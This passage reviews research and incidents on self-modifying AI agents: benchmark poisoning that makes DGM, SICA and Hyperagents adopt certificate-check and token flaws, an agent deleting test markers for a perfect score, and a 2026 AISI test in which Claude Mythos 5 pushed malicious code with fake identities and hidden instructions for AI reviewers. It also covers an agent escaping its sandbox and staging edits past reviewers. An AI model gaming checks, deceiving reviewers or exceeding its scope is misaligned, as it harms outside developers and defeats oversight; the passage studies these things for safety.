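The third system extends the DGM. The DGM uses a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn the logs into proposals, and *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The researchers tested hyperagents on coding, predicting which research papers a conference would accept, designing rewards for training robots, and grading mathematics.

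Improvements to the meta agent carried over between subjects. Meta agents developed on paper review and robotics raised the test score for grading mathematics from 0 to 0.63 within 50 rounds, while the original meta agent's median gain was zero. Part of the gain came from learning to give answers in the required format. Still, an edit to a meta agent can affect tasks very different from the ones that prompted it. Roesner and Kohno did not test whether a security flaw would also carry over.

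Hyperagents chooses parents at random, with weights that depend on an agent's score α, the average α* of the three best scores, and the number *n* of working children the agent already has:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − α*))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

If the three best agents average 0.8, an agent that scores 1.0 is about 49 times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.4, provided neither has children yet. Whoever writes the benchmark therefore strongly influences which agents have descendants.

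| System | What the agent may edit | How the system scores a change | What approves a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Its own code, prompts and tools | Share of coding tasks solved | An automatic check that the new agent runs and can edit code |
| SICA | Its whole codebase, including its oversight | Success, cost and time combined | Three AI reviewers |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Score on the chosen tasks | An automatic check that the new agent is valid |

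None of these systems requires a person to approve each change, although the researchers ran them in isolated environments and kept logs. In the main Hyperagents experiments, the agent also could not change the tests or how parents were chosen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that this restriction makes the system more stable and safer, but they also call it a limitation and report early work on letting agents change how parents are chosen. If agents could edit the tests as well, they would control the whole selector.

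Later systems mostly keep this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which tries to judge an agent by its descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools while it works on a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) explains that an agent's current score does not always predict how well it will improve itself later, so testing only the current version may miss a self-edit's effect on later improvement. Zhou and colleagues describe another system, AHE, in which each edit comes with a prediction that later results can confirm or refute. The prediction would give a reviewer something more specific to check than a higher score.

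### A perfect score from a disabled check

The DGM's developers found that the model behind their agents sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* gives an example in which an agent faked a log showing that its code had passed its tests. The log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later proceeded as if the tests had passed.

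Zhang, Hu and colleagues set the DGM to work on this problem and scored its agents from 0 to 2 for avoiding false tool use. The score relied on markers that the agent's code logged whenever a tool really ran. One agent reduced the problem without cheating and scored 1.67. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had not solved the problem. It had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them.

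The scoring function was out of the agent's reach, and the researchers hid it while the agent edited itself. But the agent could edit the code that produced the records the function examined. Keeping a selector outside the agent's code is therefore not enough if the agent controls the evidence the selector uses. This kind of gaming was more frequent when the researchers did not hide the scoring function.

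Sakana AI found the change because the archive records how each agent differs from its parent, and considers this case easy to detect. It might have been less obvious to a hurried reviewer, since the comments in the edit describe it as a switch to a more structured format. The episode is not evidence that the agent was trying to deceive anyone, because a system that tries many edits and rewards high scores can get around a test without planning to.

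Roesner and Kohno found another form of gaming in their early runs of Hyperagents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered the hidden tests and reference answers from the task's version history, which the system had left accessible. The DGM had the same leak. The Hyperagents team confirmed the problem, and Roesner and Kohno fixed it in both systems before their main experiments.

### An attacker who controls only the benchmark

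Roesner and Kohno assume an attacker who can supply only the benchmark. Such an attacker might publish a new benchmark or distribute a doctored copy of a well-known one. For a self-modifying agent, a benchmark is a dependency much like a software library. It contains tasks and tests rather than working parts of the program, but it can still influence how the agent modifies itself.

Their main experiment used a common security flaw, the failure to check a server's certificate. A program that fetches a web page over an encrypted connection normally makes this check to confirm that it has reached the right server. Without it, someone on the network can impersonate the server and read or alter the data. The program otherwise works as usual, so testing its ordinary functions will not reveal the flaw.

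The researchers prepared two sets of five coding tasks, identical except that solutions passed the poisoned set only if they contained the flaw. They let each system improve itself on one set or the other, then gave the resulting agent 10 new tasks that did not call for the flaw or hint at it. Each agent solved every new task three times, producing 30 solutions per agent.

| System and model | Flawed solutions after the poisoned set | Flawed solutions after the clean set |
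|---|---|---|
| DGM with a modified prompt, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in each of two runs | 0 of 30 in each of two runs |
| DGM with a modified prompt, gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in each of two runs | 0 of 30 in each of two runs |
| DGM with a modified prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in each of two runs | None reported |
| SICA, Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in each of two runs | 0 of 30 in each of two runs |
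| SICA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | None reported |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in each of two runs | 0 of 30 in each of two runs |

The 30 solutions in a run all come from one agent with the same instructions or tools, so they are not independent of one another, and it is better to count runs. For three pairs of system and model, both poisoned runs led to the flaw and neither clean run did. If the benchmark made no difference, the two flawed runs in a group of four would be the two poisoned ones one time in six, and this would happen in all three groups one time in 216. The benchmark almost certainly caused the flaw, and the researchers could also read the instructions and tools that produced it.

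The attack's success rate is much less certain. An attack that works half the time would still succeed in both of two runs 25% of the time. The researchers had also chosen this flaw because it did well in preliminary tests. Their poisoned sets contained only tasks designed to produce it, and they leave open whether a few bad tasks hidden in a large, ordinary benchmark would have the same effect.

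The flaw spread beyond simple page-fetching tasks. The researchers wrote five more tasks in which an encrypted connection was a minor part of something else, such as installing a package or fetching a user's profile picture. The original agents never wrote the flaw in these tasks, but the contaminated agents wrote it in 13 to 15 of 15 solutions when the task mentioned the type of connection, and in 10 to 15 when only the web address revealed it.

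### Where the attack failed

The original DGM resisted the attack. Its prompt for proposing improvements favours changes that would help with any coding task, and in early tests the researchers saw no tools that would spread the flaw. They then rewrote part of the prompt to encourage reusable code for specific kinds of problem. An attacker who controls only the benchmark could not have done this, so the DGM results do not show that the published system is vulnerable. The DGM team had chosen the original wording partly to keep agents from specialising too narrowly in the benchmark, and Roesner and Kohno think its security benefit was accidental.

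Two of the three models did not write the flaw on held-out tasks, even with the new prompt. In one run, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, built a tool that produced flawed code by default, but the agent never used it. Sonnet 4.5 built tools that handled certificates safely unless someone asked otherwise.

Sonnet 4.5 then showed no resistance in SICA or Hyperagents, so a model's resistance in one scaffold is poor evidence of how it will behave in another. The DGM's prompt may not explain the difference, because the researchers had removed some of its protective wording before testing Sonnet. The systems also pass on the flaw differently. The DGM does it through tools that write code, while the other two do it through written instructions to the agent. Sonnet 4.5 was a leading model in late 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

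Whether the agents adopted a flaw also depended on its type. Roesner and Kohno began with five flaws and dropped three after preliminary tests, because the models either avoided the flaw or already wrote it without poisoning. One of the remaining two was a real backdoor, a hidden keyword that made a program return all its records. It reached held-out tasks in only one DGM run, where the agent wrote it in 12 of 30 solutions. SICA and Hyperagents never adopted it in the four generations tested. The agents worked out why they were failing the poisoned tasks but did not make a general habit of writing the backdoor.

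They later tried two more flaws, with some success in both cases. The first was failing to check the signature on the tokens that websites use to recognise users. After evolving on a poisoned set, the modified DGM wrote this flaw in 43 of 48 solutions, SICA in 15 and Hyperagents in 35. The second was an unsafe way of reading configuration files. The modified DGM used it in all 30 solutions. SICA chose a less dangerous option that was still weaker than the safe one in 9 solutions, and Hyperagents did so in 23. Each figure comes from one run.

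All three successful flaws are common programming mistakes. This makes the attack less like Thompson's, since an attacker could not choose an arbitrary backdoor and expect the agent to adopt it. But common mistakes are easier to pass off as accidents.

### Three reviewers who were not looking for security problems

SICA's reviewers approved the harmful instruction. In the Qwen runs, all three explicitly supported making it "universal and unconditional". They objected to the proposals' complexity and testing, but treated the instruction itself as a way to improve the score.

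With Sonnet 4.5, the part of SICA that proposes changes called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it to certain cases. The committee replied only that the guidance should be simpler, and the unrestricted version remained in the final agent.

The agents in these experiments had no hidden aim. In this exchange, for example, the agent pointed out the flaw to its reviewers, which an agent trying to get it past them would not have done. The agents learned a bad habit from a misleading test and applied it too widely. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what a strategic agent would do, or whether it could spread a harmful change over several self-edits.

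In the *Less is More* experiment, people found more vulnerabilities when told to look for security problems. SICA's reviewers had received no such instruction. To test its effect, Roesner and Kohno added a fourth reviewer, running on Qwen3.5-397B, and told it to veto any proposal that raised a security issue.

In the first generation, the security reviewer acknowledged that the change appeared to weaken security but approved it, arguing that the agent would otherwise fail its tests. About half of the held-out solutions then contained the flaw. In the next generation, the reviewer objected that the proposal traded security for a higher score and demanded that the agent try with certificate checks first and turn them off only if that failed. After that, all the held-out solutions were safe.

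This is encouraging, but it was a single experiment. The rule the reviewer insisted on is also not very safe, because a program that followed it literally would reject a forged certificate on the first attempt and accept it on the second. The agent seems to have written better code than the rule required.

Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that takes effect automatically, regardless of the benchmark score. This would keep an agent from overruling a sound objection in order to score higher, but it would not have prevented the first generation's mistake, because the reviewer itself had accepted the argument based on the score.

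### What happened when the agents moved to other benchmarks

Thompson's backdoor survives a rebuild from clean source. To look for a similar effect, the researchers took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep improving itself on four different benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were flawed afterwards.

| Benchmark for further improvement | DGM with a modified prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
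|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned set | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean set | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| CWEval, a general security benchmark, with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A set that penalised this particular flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean set had almost no effect, because agents could pass it with or without the flaw. CWEval's failure is more worrying, because the benchmark tests whether code is secure as well as whether it works, and the researchers had added a task about this flaw. Like the rest of the benchmark, that task did not mention security or encrypted connections. The contaminated agents passed it about half the time because nothing in it triggered the habit. SICA reached a perfect score on the extended benchmark and still wrote the flaw in all 30 held-out solutions.

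Only the targeted set had much effect. Hyperagents removed the harmful instruction completely. SICA kept a restricted version that allowed unchecked connections when a task called for them. The DGM built a second, safe tool but kept the old one and sometimes used it. The targeted set's designers already knew which flaw to look for, but a defender who did not know about the poisoning would have had no reason to write such a test.

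Thompson's compiler actively reinserted its backdoor, whereas the flaw in the contaminated agents persisted because they inherited a bad instruction or tool and nothing in the clean benchmark gave them a reason to remove it. If someone deleted it, the agent would probably not write it again without the poisoned benchmark, because the model itself had not changed. Restoring a version from before the poisoning should work for the same reason. But the experiments did not test either remedy, and both require someone to notice the problem first.

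If an agent also trained its own weights, the result could be more like Thompson's compiler. A bad habit might then be stored in weights that nobody can interpret, and the agent could write training data that reinforced it. Robeyns and colleagues say that overseeing such a system by watching what it does would clearly be inadequate.

### Other defences

Security-related words in a task's name sometimes led the contaminated agents to write safer code. The researchers gave them a few such tasks, including one for authenticating a user. The agents checked token signatures correctly in all of these, but a Hyperagents agent still skipped the certificate check in a task called "secure_fetch".

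The success with tokens is less reassuring than it looks because the DGM had built a tool that left out the signature check when a task used ordinary words and kept it when a task used security-related ones. A tester who asked only about security would have seen correct code. The backdoors in event-stream's dependency and Orion also stayed inactive during testing because attackers designed them to, but nobody asked the DGM for a tool that behaved this way.

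Better models may help less than hoped because, although they know more about security, they may also be better at finding ways to pass a test. In the early runs with leaked answers, Sonnet 4.5 was more vulnerable because it was good at finding those answers, which contained the flaw.

Designers can also give the agent a second benchmark that includes security tests and that outsiders cannot change. Roesner and Kohno propose this but did not try it. Their CWEval result suggests that the tests would need to closely resemble the agent's real work, because a few generic security tasks could easily miss a habit that appears only in certain contexts.

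Ordinary code review might have worked well in these cases. Roesner and Kohno say existing analysis tools could easily spot the certificate flaw, because the agents' instructions and tools openly turned the check off. Someone who read the evolved agent could have found it too. That is the most important difference from Thompson's compiler, where the source was clean and reading it would have revealed nothing. Roesner and Kohno expect attackers to try subtler flaws, although they note that a subtler benchmark may be less effective at changing the agent.

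They also cite Shi and colleagues, whose experiments with simulated human supervisors suggest that even limited supervision can greatly reduce the loss of safety as agents modify themselves. Real supervisors may be less attentive than simulated ones, but they would not have to read every line an agent writes. They could sensibly start with changes to its standing instructions and to the tools it uses to write code, because one bad line there can affect every program the agent writes afterwards.

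## July 2026: an AI agent submits malicious code to an open-source project

In July 2026, an AI agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. This happened during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Unlike the agents in the poisoned-benchmark experiments, it tried to mislead its reviewer. However, it was working on a task that AISI had assigned, and it was trying to change someone else's code rather than its own.

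### The test and its conditions

AISI measures models' hacking skills on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must break in and retrieve hidden data called a flag. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of a new range with an existing one, in which researchers tested seven models over 122 runs in total. In 10 of those runs, they found 19 actions outside the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

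Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by one agent, so counting runs is more informative. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

AISI had given the agents open internet access to download tools, so they did not have to break out of a sandbox. It had also switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous uses of a model. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, and writes that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training.

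In some runs, the task was also misconfigured. The instructions prohibited the agent from using a network it needed for the intended solution, so an obedient agent could not have finished. Mythos 5 received these faulty instructions in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

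AISI stresses that the public cannot use the models in this configuration. That caveat is fair for the classifiers, but the other conditions are less unusual, since many companies give coding agents internet access and sometimes assign them tasks that cannot be done as described.

### A pull request and several invented people

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then guessed that the target network fetched software from GitHub, searched there for projects that matched the theme of the exercise, and chose one. The project's maintainer was a real developer with no connection to AISI.

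The agent researched the project's maintainers, opened an account under a false identity and submitted a pull request with hidden malicious code. It also emailed the maintainer to urge approval. When an outside developer examined the code and warned publicly that it was malicious, the agent posted reassurances from fake accounts. It told a reviewer that the problem was an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and then tried to put the malicious code back. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. XenoSpectrum reports that the agent continued until it reached its token limit, the cap on how much text a run may process.

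Anthropic called this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It also resembles what a strategic agent would do, because the agent planned several steps ahead and adjusted its story to what reviewers had noticed. But AISI had set the goal, which ended with the run.

The agent also hid instructions where it expected other people's AI coding assistants to find and follow them. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined the eight other Mythos 5 runs with out-of-scope actions and found that in five of them the agent had anticipated AI code review and tried to steer the reviewer in the same way. The AI reviewers discussed earlier only overlooked flaws, but an AI reviewer that reads a hostile change is also exposed to any instructions its author has put there.

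One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. The runs were supposed to be independent, but AISI had unintentionally let one run pass resources to the next.

### A refusal and a network alert

The maintainer refused the pull request. A member of the public had opened the code earlier but was suspicious of it and used an isolated environment, so it did no damage. The Record reported that the agent "planted malicious code in a real software project", which overstates what happened, because the code was proposed but never merged. AISI has found no real-world harm, but writes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

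AISI learned of the attack separately. On the morning of 28 July, general network monitoring alerted its security team to data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the pull request, and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The out-of-scope behaviour had started on 25 July. Nobody was monitoring the evaluation for such behaviour as it ran, so an agent that made less conspicuous connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

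AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and it resumed most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The incident resembles XZ Utils mostly in the social pressure. In both cases a contributor with an invented identity hid malicious code in an apparently useful change, and other accounts pressed an individual maintainer to be more accommodating. At XZ Utils the link between those accounts is inferred, whereas AISI has the transcript in which one agent created them. The main difference is that Jia Tan spent more than two years earning a position in which nobody else had to approve the backdoor. Mythos 5 had a new account, no history and at most a few days,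 and the maintainer could still refuse. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how a maintainer would treat an agent that had already earned trust.

### Replaying the run with corrected facts

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas" and treated them as part of the simulation. If this was a reasonable mistake, the main lesson of the incident would be to make test environments clearer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up study, tested whether it was by replaying the run.

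A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. In the real run, the summary described the maintainer as a simulated person. That guess became part of the record that later steps relied on, much as a fabricated test log did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its pull request and replaced the misleading words with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the agent was on the live internet. Starting from each edited summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

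With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued to prepare or attempt an attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section stating that the maintainers were out of scope, that the agent must not attack them, and that it should undo what it had already done. It still continued in three of 25 runs.

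Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise those three runs, and an agent that ignores an explicit prohibition 12% of the time is not safe to leave unsupervised. But forbidding the attack usually stopped it, as in the other 22 runs, whereas telling Mythos 5 that its target was real made no measurable difference. AISI's original instructions contained no such prohibition. It might work better still in the operator's instructions than in the agent's notes, especially since the notes still listed the attack among the planned next steps.

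Like Mythos 5, three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) frequently continued in situations where they said, when asked, that someone would be harmed. For some of these models, the gap between answers and actions depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 did not attack in these replays.

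Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured that conclusion. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but many human developers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code. In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

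Mythos 5 also gave that answer more often the longer an attack went on. The researchers used a model to assess the evidence, and it classified the new information as evidence against a link to the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and as evidence for a link in only one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let Mythos 5 finish its task. They had no access to Anthropic's training data, so this explanation is a hypothesis.

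It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 believed any of this. The answers and the attacks came from separate continuations, so a model might assess the harm correctly when asked but never reason about it while working. This is consistent with another result from the replays, in which only 11 to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

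Asking an agent whether its proposed change is harmful is therefore a weak check, and so is relying on its explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic found one of its own monitors would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Reviewers have to check the claims in an agent's reasoning against something the agent did not write.

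### Attack rates in 100 simulated scenarios

Because the replays all started from one unusual run, AISI generated 100 different cybersecurity challenges to find out how common the behaviour was. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts, and its scope named a permitted target. Another model simulated the environment, including the internet. The researchers recorded whether the model being tested targeted anyone else, such as an open-source maintainer. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the scope.

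| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
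| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders and stopped mainly because they looked impractical, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have carried them out. Opus 5.5 never got as far as developing and testing such attacks. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs hit the limit on text length before they were due to end.

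GPT-6 Astra's 32% is difficult to interpret because in 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked because it had concluded that nobody could be hurt. Even so, the attacks broke the rules of the task. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that the model made such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

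All these rates come from scenarios designed to tempt a model after it has failed repeatedly, so they are not estimates of how often an agent would attack anyone during ordinary work.

### Why Anthropic's newer models attacked less

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's went from 0% to 7% to 32% as they became more capable, so greater capability alone does not explain Anthropic's improvement.

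Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day as AISI, drawing on transcripts of the incident and comparing Mythos 5 with other models. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations used different methods but agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved this way much less. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test.

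AISI's doubt is based on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 suggested that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and identified that purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked it afterwards. The later Anthropic models did both much more often. In the replays, too, models that suspected an alignment test generally did not attack. This suspicion differs from GPT-6 Astra's and probably biases the results in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks researchers are checking its conduct has a reason to hold back, while one that thinks its surroundings are fake may see no harm in attacking.

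At Mythos 5's rate, 300 runs would contain about 180 attacks, but Mythos 5.1 made one. If the two models had the same underlying tendencies, suspicion of a test would have had to prevent all but one of those attacks. That is possible if Mythos 5.1 recognises nearly every test, whether or not it writes this down, but it seems more likely that training accounts for at least part of the drop.

The drop may still be smaller than AISI's figures suggest. In September, Anthropic had tested the same two models in different simulations and found severely harmful actions in about 30% of Mythos 5.1's runs, against roughly 80% of Mythos 5's, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Those results are from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four other cases in which the company's testing partner told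 Claude it had no internet access but had connected it by mistake. The two studies counted different things, so Anthropic's 30% does not contradict AISI's 0.3%, but the difference shows how much an attack rate depends on the scenarios chosen.

A more realistic simulation would help separate the two explanations, because a model that had only learned to spot tests should attack again when it can no longer tell that it is being tested. AISI says it is working on such a simulation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is also reviewing the transcripts.

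### The RubyGems campaign

Two months before AISI's test, someone flooded RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby programming language, with packages. The first appeared on 5 May 2026, and more than 2,000 followed on 11 and 12 May, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026). RubyGems stopped accepting new users for about four days. Smaller batches arrived later in May and in June.

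In September, the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx attributed the packages to a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author fields, and the code looked as if a language model had written it. Neither point is strong evidence, since anyone can pick a name or use a model. OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents took over a disused German wiki that May, and the researchers found that the packages fetched similar files to those agents, by the same methods. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this overlap the most convincing part of the case.

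OpenAI was still investigating on 15 September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). But Järviniemi and colleagues cite a RubyGems notice of 11 September as one of OpenAI's own published notices on misalignment, and count the attack among incidents that involved OpenAI's models. The attribution is probably right, then, although the public evidence is less direct than AISI's transcripts.

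The agents seem to have been collecting public documents from British local councils, using the registry and a linked documentation site to reach them. Some packages also tried to steal access keys, but Willison could not tell whether they succeeded. Unlike Mythos 5, these agents made little effort to look harmless. For example, a comment in one package described the code as malicious. The agents uploaded new packages under their own accounts, which did not require a maintainer's approval. The episode is therefore evidence of agents abusing a registry on a large scale, but it does not show that they can get harmful changes past a reviewer.

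## Whether an agent could stage changes to itself in the same way

The test files in XZ Utils and the empty class in SolarWinds' Orion did nothing by themselves. Both are examples of staging, which means making changes that seem harmless on their own so that a later change, or several changes together, can do harm.

A strategic agent might stage changes to itself in the same way. It would gain its reviewers' trust by proposing self-edits that really improve it, and include some changes that matter only later or in combination. According to UK AISI, a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company could, for example, weaken safeguards, introduce subtle bugs into oversight systems, or poison the training data of future models.

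To put the claim more exactly, let h(S) be the harm that a set S of accepted edits causes. Staging requires edits e₁, …, eₙ for which

h({eᵢ}) ≈ 0 for every i, but h({e₁, …, eₙ}) is large

A reviewer who judges each edit separately sees only that edit's near-zero harm. Checking every combination is impractical, since 100 accepted edits form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Testing the whole agent after each edit checks all the edits so far together, but only for behaviour the tests cover.

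Ordinary software changes can also combine to cause harm by accident. The claim that an agent planned such a combination therefore needs more support than the fact that harmful combinations are possible.

### What the human attackers relied on

The XZ Utils attack met all six conditions in the table. The SolarWinds intruders met fewer, because they changed files during the build and never needed a reviewer's trust. An agent that did not meet one of the conditions might therefore still be able to stage changes to itself.

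| Condition | How XZ Utils met it | Public evidence about agents |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden aim | Jia Tan contributed for over two years before releasing a backdoor | Unknown over long periods; one model often hid sabotage within a single simulated task |
| Continuity of purpose | One identity carried the plan through | Unknown; some models continue sabotage that they find under way |
| Trust that lowers scrutiny | By 2024 nobody had to approve Jia Tan's commits | Present |
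| Scarce reviewers | Collin maintained the project mostly alone | Present |
| Parts nobody reads | Binary test files hid the code | Present |
| Influence over the tests | Jia Tan set up much of the automated testing | Partly present; research systems often keep the final test out of the agent's reach |

Two of the conditions, a hidden aim and continuity of purpose, depend on the agent itself. The others depend mostly on the company that runs it, and Anthropic has published enough about its own practices to give a rough picture of those conditions.

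### How much code Claude writes and who reads it

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing put Claude's share of the company's code contributions at over 90%, a figure reflected in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). In June, the company had put the share of merged code at over 80%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying in January that AI wrote all of his own code and "pretty much 100%" of the rest of the company's. Anthropic's figures are probably more reliable than his estimate. None of these figures shows how much of the code belonged to Claude Code or to the systems that train and test Claude, so they don't measure how often Claude edits itself.

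Cherny said he had submitted 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before. People cannot read code with much care at that pace. A colleague who spent 15 minutes on each pull request would need more than 12 hours to review all 49.

Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that, by the company's own analysis, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third of them is a real improvement. But a reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may share its blind spots. The article adds that some people already see human review as a bottleneck. Little is public about how many changes a person also reads, or whether edits to Claude's own tests and training systems get extra attention.

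Volunteer maintainers have fewer resources than Anthropic's engineers, and an agent can put pressure on them too. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected an autonomous agent's pull request. The agent then published an article attacking him to make him change his mind.

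Trust in Claude has already changed how Anthropic reviews security. The company built a tool that uses Claude to check new project designs for possible vulnerabilities. The tool saved the application security team most of its time, and Anthropic gave it a larger role after becoming confident that Claude assessed risk accurately. That is sensible if Claude remains accurate, but trusting a model means trusting every copy of it, which is broader than trusting one human contributor.

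A useful change can also spread without anyone trusting its author. An OpenAI agent broke out of its sandbox to submit a pull request to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that six successive records then used the change, one of them submitted by Claude Opus 4.7. Nothing suggests the change was harmful, but other contestants built on work the agent had no permission to submit.

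An agent's changes to itself could include parts that nobody reads. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A person can therefore approve a change without having chosen, or even noticed, many of its details. Training data is even less likely to be read in full, and nobody can read a model's weights.

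According to Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), Claude also generates training data for future Claude models, monitors AI agents at Anthropic and helps assess whether newly trained models are aligned. In their test of such an assessment, a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not flag two harmless ones. But the three models had not been trained to hide what they did, so the result is weak evidence about whether an assessment would catch a strategic agent.

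Agents can exploit a test without a long-term plan. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the markers its test relied on.

### AISI's tests for sabotage of safety research

AISI has tested whether models sabotage safety research without being told to. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Another model played the user and made up the results of the tested model's actions.

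Each scenario specified a reason for the research, a task such as generating training data, a degree of autonomy, and whether the research would change the tested model or a different one. In the safety scenarios, the model playing the user had instructions to make the work seem contrary to the tested model's interests and to draw out hidden sabotage, so the tests were more provocative than ordinary work.

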